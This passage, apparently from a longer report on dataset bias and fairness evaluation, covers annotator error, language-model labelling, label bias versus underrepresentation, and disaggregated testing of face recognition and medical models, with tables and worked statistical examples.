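A stronger objection to all these alternatives is that some disagreement is only error. A model that reproduces the answers of someone who clicked without reading is no use to anyone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a software fault. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

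One way to find the errors is to ask the same person again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement:

label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true answer for the item, β is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's steady tendency, and σ is a temporary lapse, such as one caused by tiredness. If someone correctly calls a claim true on Monday but calls it false on Tuesday, the second answer is probably a lapse. If two people each repeat their own answer but disagree with each other, the disagreement comes from something lasting about them. If everyone makes the same mistake, the item itself is probably ambiguous. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues also let the true answer differ between annotators.

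Another way to tell errors from real variation is to ask annotators for their reasons. In a dataset called VariErr, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. In a second round, described in *EVADE* (2025), annotators judged whether each explanation supported the label. A label is likely to be an error if its explanation fails, but conflicting labels that both have sound explanations show real variation. In the invented example, the three minority annotators could explain what the phrase means and would presumably give the same answer a week later, so their votes should not count as errors. Simpler checks find the worst cases. For example, the DICES team looked for people who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating.

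These checks can't resolve every case, because an annotator can be consistently wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone without medical knowledge who twice rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures. A reference book could confirm that claim, but not whether an annotator with racist beliefs who finds a slur acceptable has made a mistake or expressed a point of view. Whoever builds the dataset therefore has to decide which reasons are valid.

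### When language models do the labelling

Many developers and researchers now have language models label text in place of people. The models' labels can resemble some people's more than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with human annotators on content moderation and counted how many members of each group were among the quarter of annotators nearest to the model. With model profiles built from three of its datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. With a profile built from a fourth dataset, the pattern varied between models. Asking one model ten times is therefore a poor substitute for asking ten people, because all ten answers would lean the same way.

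Researchers have tried to correct this by telling the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex or ethnicity, but *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement with human annotators. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines which groups the technique helps and which it hurts. Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can match them. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tests 17 models, estimates this limit for hate speech in Bangla by having 55 people from varied backgrounds label 100 examples.

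Researchers can draw wrong conclusions from a model's labels even when those labels usually match people's. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. It used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one from reference labels. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and in half for the small ones. In most of these cases, the models' labels missed a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

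A dishonest researcher could choose among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt to produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. Better models reduced the risk, but accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation. The most important factor was how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance.

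Human labels were the best protection against false findings. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

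## Whether missing people, wrong labels or revealing features do most harm

When a model works worse for one group, the usual advice is to collect more data on that group. This can be expensive and intrusive, so it matters whether missing people are the main cause. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* by deliberately damaging training data in different ways and comparing the results.

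### Faults added to seven datasets

Ceccon and colleagues used five tables of records and two collections of medical images. They used one table, Adult, twice, which made eight comparisons between a historically advantaged group and a disadvantaged one. Each model predicted a yes-or-no label, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, without being given the person's group. A positive label usually meant something that helps the person, such as good credit or a detected disease.

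The team either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of their positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. With the original Adult data, for example, the model detected 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women, a gap of 0.08.

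| Dataset, disadvantaged group and positive label | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women, high income | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: unmarried people, high income | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas: Black defendants, no reoffending | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime: non-white communities, low violent crime | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
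| Folktables: non-white people, in work | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German: people aged 25 or under, good credit | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH chest X-rays: women, disease present | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: dark skin, tumour present | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two comparisons, women in Adult and women in the chest X-rays. Even in Adult, removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09, so nearly all the widening came from removing the rest. When unmarried people were removed, the gap narrowed, because the model detected 37% of their high earners instead of 29%. A likely reason is that only 7% of unmarried people in Adult had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained on both groups learns to give anyone who seems unmarried a lower chance of a high income, which a model trained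 only on married people does not learn to do.

Wrong labels did more harm than missing people. In the Adult dataset, mislabelling a fifth of high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between women and men as much as removing every woman did. When all of them were mislabelled, the model detected only 5% of high-earning women.

The gap on Compas was slightly smaller with all the labels flipped than with none, an apparent exception, but the true positive rate had fallen from 85% to 22% for White defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. With another type of model, both rates fell to zero, so the gap vanished. Any report of a gap should therefore include both groups' rates.

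Ceccon and colleagues also combined missing people with wrong labels. When they flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, leaving the group out altogether gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons. A model trained without the group applies what it learned from other people, whose labels are correct, while a model trained with the group also learns that its members get fewer positive labels. However, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation in five of those six comparisons, so the evidence that biased labels can cancel the benefit of including people is stronger than the evidence that including them does harm. In Adult, including women narrowed the gap by 0.13 when their labels were correct, but made almost no difference when 20% of their positive labels were flipped.

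### Why revealing features make wrong labels worse

A revealing feature is an input, such as a first name on a CV, that lets a model infer which group a person belongs to. As in the oximeter example, wrong labels for one group lower only that group's scores if the model can tell the groups apart, and lower everyone's scores by a smaller amount if it cannot.

A model that cannot infer sex produces a smaller gap between men and women, but it can still do harm. Suppose an employer accepts applicants who score above 50%. Half the applicants with certain qualifications are women, and 60% of each sex would do well in the job, but the training records mark every successful woman as a failure. A model that can infer sex gives these men 60% and these women 0%, so it rejects only the women. A model that cannot infer sex gives them all 30% and rejects everyone. Something close to this happened in Compas.

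To measure how much the inputs revealed, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to guess each person's group. They scored it by how often it correctly ranked a random pair with one person from each group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.93 in the four comparisons that had the widest gaps (Crime, the chest X-rays and both uses of Adult) and below 0.70 in Compas and Folktables. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the team also took single datasets and removed the most revealing features one at a time. Flipped labels widened the gap less as the remaining inputs revealed less about each person's group.

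Developers might conclude that they should remove such features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out a condition under which this helps. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, Z the feature in question and X all the other features. A model trained on Y′ will predict Y better without Z if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

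If, among people who are alike in every other feature, Z goes up with the label but down with the truth, or the reverse, then using Z moves the scores towards the label and away from the truth. The proof assumes that the score changes linearly with Z.

Their example is two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests using neighbourhood as a feature will give the less frequent offender the higher risk score.

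The condition involves the true outcome, so nobody can check it from the training data alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data from the study of the cost-based health score, because those data record both costs and illness. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 features and another to predict them from only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. The researchers had not injected this label bias, so the result supports Ceccon and colleagues' finding beyond artificially biased data.

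If label errors are random and unrelated to any feature, extra features generally help. But adding a person's group as a feature can't correct biased labels. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted doctors' diabetes diagnoses from age, race and body mass index. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, the model underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

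### When a group's own numbers matter

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of training data:

error ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

n_g is the number of training cases from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first term is the error that only more data from the group can reduce, the second is the error that more data from any group can reduce, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but starts at different levels. Records from both groups help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help to estimate its starting level.

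In an invented example, a group makes up 400 of 10,000 training cases, p and q are both 0.5, and c is 5%. A developer can add up to 1,200 more cases.

| | Error now | 1,200 cases added from the group | 1,200 added from other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly group-specific (a = 2, b = 1) | 16.0% | 10.9% | 15.9% |
| Mostly shared (a = 0.2, b = 10) | 16.0% | 14.9% | 15.4% |

The error starts out the same in both cases, but more data on the group removes a third of it in one and very little in the other.

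Rolf and colleagues found both patterns when they fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a model classified pictures of animals and vehicles by whether each travels by air or land. According to the fitted curve, raising the number of animal pictures from 500 to 5,000 in a training set of 10,000 cuts the error on animals by about two-thirds. The same change in the number of women in Adult cuts the error for women by less than 5%. The estimates are imprecise, but they agree with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that the number of women in Adult hardly matters as long as there are some.

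The formula also shows that even a developer who cares only about average error shouldn't neglect small groups, because the first cases from a group improve the model more than later ones do. If groups differ only in size and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data.

Chest X-rays provide good evidence that a model can perform worse for a group when its training data include too few people from that group. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on men only, on women only and on mixtures, keeping the number of images and of cases of each disease the same. Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the average result for it was still significantly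 worse than with an equal mix. But an equal mix did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, so balancing the data removed the loss without detectably worsening results for either sex. The finding held for three types of network and in a second X-ray collection.

Ceccon and colleagues used the same NIH images and the same type of network, and also found an effect. Removing all women from the training data lowered the true positive rate for women from 44% to 39%. The effect had the same direction in both studies, and their conclusions differ mainly in how much it matters compared with wrong labels.

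Evidence for speech and skin disease is similar. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) cites an 18.6% improvement from training speech recognition only on that dialect rather than on a mixture of it and mainstream American English. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that further training on images of diverse skin narrows the performance gap between skin tones.

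### Why the results differ

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how a neural network represents each input, as a list of numbers, before it gives an answer. If cases with the same label produce similar lists in two groups, training on either group prepares the network for both. If the lists differ, it must be trained on examples from both.

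An experiment with red and green handwritten digits illustrated this. A network had to classify each digit as odd or even. The amount of red or green in the retraining data made almost no difference to accuracy on either colour. But accuracy on digits above 5 dropped sharply when the data contained few of them, because the network has to learn what a 7 looks like before it can classify it as odd.

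They also proved a limit for networks whose internal lists stay fixed while the final step is retrained:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Among cases with the same label, the share that falls in a given region of the network's internal space can differ between the two groups, and ε is the largest such difference. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, changing the mix of groups can change either group's accuracy by at most five points.

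In real datasets, the effect of training on a group's data varied widely. One chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. A group's share of the original data, the model's initial accuracy on that group and the group's share of positive cases were all unreliable predictors of whether more of its data would help. The distance between the model's internal representations of the groups was a better predictor. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised average group accuracy by two to three points.

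This partly reconciles the studies. In a table like Folktables, age and schooling probably predict employment in much the same way for white and non-white people, and a simple model needs few examples to learn the pattern. A network trained on images has to learn what disease looks like from the pixels, so there is more it can fail to learn when one kind of body is absent. The training method also matters, since Alloula and colleagues found effects up to ten times as steep when they trained whole networks, as Larrazabal and colleagues did, instead of only the final step. But Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, concluded that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps between men and women in X-ray results, and that peculiarities of each dataset mattered more than anatomy.

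Sometimes the main gap in a dataset is in the kinds of cases it covers, rather than the kinds of people. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested what the internal features of a model trained on skin-cancer images, mostly of lighter skin, could distinguish. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across categories, fell from 0.62 on familiar cancers to 0.21 on categories that were mostly unfamiliar, such as inflammation and infection. The gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the group with the worst results varied. With only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, the study can't rule out a consistent skin-tone effect. But it suggests that more cancer images from dark-skinned patients would not help a clinic that mostly sees eczema and scabies.

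All of these results depend on the test labels. If they have the same bias as the training labels, adding people from a group can improve the model's measured accuracy by teaching it the bias more thoroughly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trained models on biased outlines of objects in pictures of faces. When the bias rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the biased outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against correct ones. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls such test labels a "biased ruler". In its experiments, training on biased labels widened the gap between age groups by 66%, and balancing the data by case difficulty left the gap unchanged.

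### How far injected faults resemble real ones

Ceccon and colleagues left their test labels unaltered, but those labels may still be wrong. Compas records whether the justice system caught someone reoffending, and software extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. The experiments therefore measure the effect of bias added to whatever the datasets already had.

The injected faults were also simpler than real ones. Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, so those who remained were typical of their group, whereas people missing from real data often differ from those present. They also flipped labels at random among the group's positive cases. Real labelling errors tend to cluster, for instance among patients who have mild symptoms or live far from a clinic, and a model could learn such a pattern even if its inputs contained no information about group membership.

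There is also no common scale for comparing the faults. Flipping positive labels to negative directly lowers the true positive rate, the main measure in the study, though gaps in balanced accuracy also grew in most of the datasets. Removing an entire group and flipping all its positive labels are both extreme cases. A 20% error rate is more realistic, given that some oximeters missed more than half of low-oxygen readings in patients with dark skin. The ranking of the faults could change in a dataset with good labels and groups whose input data differ greatly.

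### Whether to collect more data on a group

The case for collecting more data about a group is strongest when the group is almost absent from the dataset, the inputs are images or speech, and the labels are trustworthy. The case is weak when the group's labels are biased, or when the model's error on the group has stopped falling as more examples are added. Rolf and colleagues add that targeted collection can subject people to more surveillance or bypass their consent.

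Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group is scarce, they recommend prioritising testing over training, since a developer can't otherwise find out how well the model works for that group. The same data can reveal label bias if someone obtains a better measure of the truth for even a small sample, such as blood tests for a few hundred patients.

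A pilot study can then show whether more training data would help. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews from two genres. They fitted their formula to 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose the mix for a larger dataset. On average, the model's error on its worse genre was lower with this mix than with equal shares or population shares, and its overall error was no higher. But when they planned a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A pilot of that size can suggest whether to collect more reviews from a group, but not exactly how many.

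## Averages that hide groups and individuals

Researchers could compare the effects of missing people and wrong labels only because they measured each group's results separately. Developers often report a single average over all test cases, which can favour a model that fails a small group badly.

Suppose 90% of the people a model is used on belong to one group and 10% to another. Model 1 is wrong about 1% of the large group and 30% of the small one. Model 2 is wrong about 4% of each.

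| | Errors among 9,000 people in the large group | Errors among 1,000 people in the small group | All errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 300 | 390 | 3.9% |
| Model 2 | 360 | 40 | 400 | 4.0% |

A developer who looks only at the overall error rate will choose model 1, which makes 10 fewer mistakes in total but 260 more in the small group. That choice also depends on each group's share of the test data. If the small group made up 11% of the test cases, model 1's overall error rate would be 4.2% and model 2's would be lower.

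### A trend that reverses in the total

Sometimes a trend appears in every group but reverses when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Suppose a company updates its speech recognition software and counts the voice messages that the software transcribes wrongly.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
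| Local accent | 45 of 900 (5%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Other accents | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| All messages | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) |

The error rate fell for both groups, yet the overall rate rose, because speakers with other accents now send 40% of the messages instead of 10%. A manager who saw only the overall rate might cancel a good update. The overall rate is still the right figure for someone who has to staff the complaints line.

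Splitting the data can also mislead. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment will hide its benefit. An analyst therefore has to know how the groups arose before choosing a comparison.

### Gender Shades

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for each group. The best-known case concerned software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three companies had documented its product's results on the existing benchmarks for this task.

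Those benchmarks would have revealed little about women with darker skin. One of the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, a US government collection of 500 public figures, included about 22 such women (4.4%). The pair therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations tend towards either end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the pair called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using only the two categories that the products offered.

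| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, but about twice as high for women with darker skin.

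The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the Nordic ones, so picture quality might have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter women, but picture quality is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, so the cause need not be skin colour itself.

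In August 2018, researchers ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Nobody had given the companies the benchmark, so they probably had not simply tuned their products to it. The researchers also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out, and found that Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 22.5%. These high error rates suggest that public criticism sped up the improvements at the other three companies, although nobody knows how Amazon's and Kairos's products had performed a year earlier.

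### Face recognition since then

Unlike software that guesses gender, face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a match between two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). *FRTE Demographics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, explains that the two errors have different causes. Poor lighting or a badly aimed camera produces false negatives, so better photography can reduce them. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from some groups. A system normally uses one threshold for everybody, so it cannot allow for these differences.

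NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test in which algorithms search for 858,098 visa-style photographs in a database of border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Its examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, the rate is no more than 3 times that of East European women. The size of the disparity can therefore depend heavily on which algorithm a buyer chooses.

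NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. Compared with East European women, the database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women but fewer than half as many West African women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the false match rate for each pair of faces compared would be about 60 times as high for East Asian women, and 50 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. The smaller ratio reported for West African women would then reflect much the same weakness in telling faces apart.

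The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software that British police use to identify people in images such as CCTV footage. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. When the person's photograph was in the database and the laboratory set no minimum similarity score, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false.

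| Threshold | Correct matches found, everyone | False positives, everyone | False positives, White people | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for all Black people but only 0.4% for Black men, so the average was misleading. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different gap, with the software finding 99.0% of the Asian men who were in the database and 83.0% of the Black men.

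The laboratory did not publish the threshold that police use. The Home Office wrote that the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to use a system they knew to be biased because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

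A false positive puts the person whose photograph is in the database at risk, since police may start to investigate them. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if searches followed the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, with a threshold of 0.70. Black women were about 1% of the arrests it counted but 9% of the false top matches, while White men were 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top matches. White men would still be the largest group among those wrongly picked out, because police search for them so often. Counting false matches without the number of searches would hide which group the software performs worst for.

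The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match, and that police treat it as intelligence, not evidence. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work, and such checks have failed elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant.

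The British results also come from tests of old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions have much less bias. The Home Office plans to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm reports that, at some settings, it is accurate with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

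### What lies behind a gap

A gap between two groups may come from another factor that is present in both. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Sony's AI division built to trace such causes. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented and were paid. The subjects reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting.

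Three widely available face verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". Researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair without collecting more pictures of women. Models that outline the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white beards badly.

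The dataset also helped explain why software that detects people in pictures was more accurate for darker skin on Sony's images but for lighter skin on another benchmark. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, one such model showed no significant difference by skin tone. As in Simpson's paradox, the overall comparison had mixed the effect of skin tone with that of how much of each person's body was visible.

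### Groups that nobody has named

Sony's researchers could find the effect of beards because someone had recorded which people had them. Medical datasets often have a single label for a disease that takes several forms, and a model may detect the common form well while missing the dangerous one. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in a 2020 paper.

One of their examples was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already been treated. The team measured how often a model gave a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. The figure was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model did worse on the untreated patients, for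 whom a missed diagnosis matters most, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the tube.

They described three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the important forms of a disease in advance and label the test images accordingly, which is reliable but slow. A person can look through the model's mistakes for a common pattern, or a program can sort the images into clusters and compare the error rate in each. The last two methods take less work, but they can miss a group that is rare or that looks much like the others.

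Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed in 2018, deals with groups that the model's inputs can describe, including ones nobody has thought to check. A model can be calibrated for men, women, the young and the old, yet miscalibrated for every combination of sex and age. Suppose a model gives everyone in this table a score of 20%, and the four combinations are equally large.

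| Actual rate | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A check by sex finds no error, and neither does a check by age, yet the score is ten points wrong for everyone. Multicalibration starts from a large family of overlapping groups, such as every group that up to three recorded features can define. The requirement is that for every group S in the family and every score level v,

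| average(Y − score), among people in S with a score near v | ≤ α

Here Y is the outcome (1 or 0), the outer bars mean that the sign is ignored, and α is a small tolerance such as 0.05. The definition leaves out combinations of group and score level that contain hardly anyone. The algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone the same score, such as 0.5.
2. Search for a group and score level where the average outcome differs from the average score by more than α.
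3. Move the scores of those people by that difference.
4. Repeat until no such group is left.

The process always ends, even though correcting one group can create errors in another that overlaps with it, because each correction reduces the model's mean squared error. Moving the scores of a share s of the population by their average error d reduces it by s × d². If every score starts at 0.5, the mean squared error starts at 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction affects at least 1% of people and is larger than 0.05, it removes at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. Instead of checking the groups one by one, developers can train a second model to predict the first one's errors, and any pattern it finds marks a group that needs correcting.

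The guarantee covers only the groups in the family. It would protect patients without a chest drain only if some rule in the family could detect from the image whether a drain was present. Like ordinary calibration, it does not protect against faulty labels, such as the oximeter readings.

### Many groups and few people

Checking more groups soon runs into a shortage of data. Five characteristics with four values each define 4⁵, or 1,024, groups. If a model is wrong about 5% of a group and a developer tests it on 100 of its members, the 95% margin of error is

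1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.043,

or about ±4 points, so the developer can't distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 8% with any confidence. Even this would take 102,400 test cases, assuming the groups were equally easy to find. Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 1,800 people per group and nearly 1.9 million in total.

Chance also produces false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is 5% in all 1,024 groups. With 100 cases in each, about 29 groups will show an error rate of 10% or more, and about 6 will show no errors at all. A newspaper could report that the model fails some groups at least twice as often as the true rate, and a company could advertise that it makes no errors for others, but both results would be due to chance.

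Sony's dataset shows how small groups become when real data are divided by several attributes at once. Age group, pronoun, region of ancestry and skin tone divide it into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best-served and worst-served groups, they therefore considered only those with at least ten people and required stronger evidence the more pairs they compared. This guards against false alarms but leaves the smallest groups unexamined. Making the dataset larger would be expensive. The team collected 28,703 images to obtain the final 10,318, at a cost of nearly $308,500, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and the data platform.

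When groups are small, statisticians can use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards those of similar groups, and furthest for the groups with the least data. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but a small group that really is different will look more like the others than it is.

Small samples can also make an unequal system appear equal. The false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women in the British police test came from 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for White people. At the stricter threshold of 0.85, the rates were 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, a difference that the National Physical Laboratory considered too small to assess as statistically significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups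 are not significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. Even if none of 60 people triggered a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. A better criterion would state the largest acceptable difference and require enough data to rule out anything larger.

### From groups to persons

A prediction about a person is an average over people who look alike in the records, however finely the data is divided. Suppose 10% of a city's 70-year-olds have an emergency hospital admission each year, as do 16% of its residents with asthma. A model that uses only age gives a 70-year-old woman with asthma a score of 10%, while one that uses only asthma gives her 16%. Both models can be perfectly calibrated, but each score describes a group she belongs to rather than her alone. Adding more features narrows the comparison to people more like her, but leaves fewer of them to average over.

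Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested how well such features predict one person's future across 484 outcomes. Their data came from a study that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, with extra families in which the parents were unmarried. They used more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age 9 to predict the children's circumstances at age 15, including their health, schooling, friendships and family income.

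For each outcome, the team trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best on one part of the data and measured it on another, so that a lucky winner would not look better than it was. They used this measure:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error / the squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

The score is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than the average. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than the average.

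An R² of 0.03 means that predictions differ little from person to person. If 20% of young people have some outcome, a calibrated model with that R² produces scores with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so most young people would score between 13% and 27%. An agency that offered help to families scoring 27% would reach about a third more cases than if it had chosen at random, but nearly three-quarters of the families it picked would not have had the outcome even without help.

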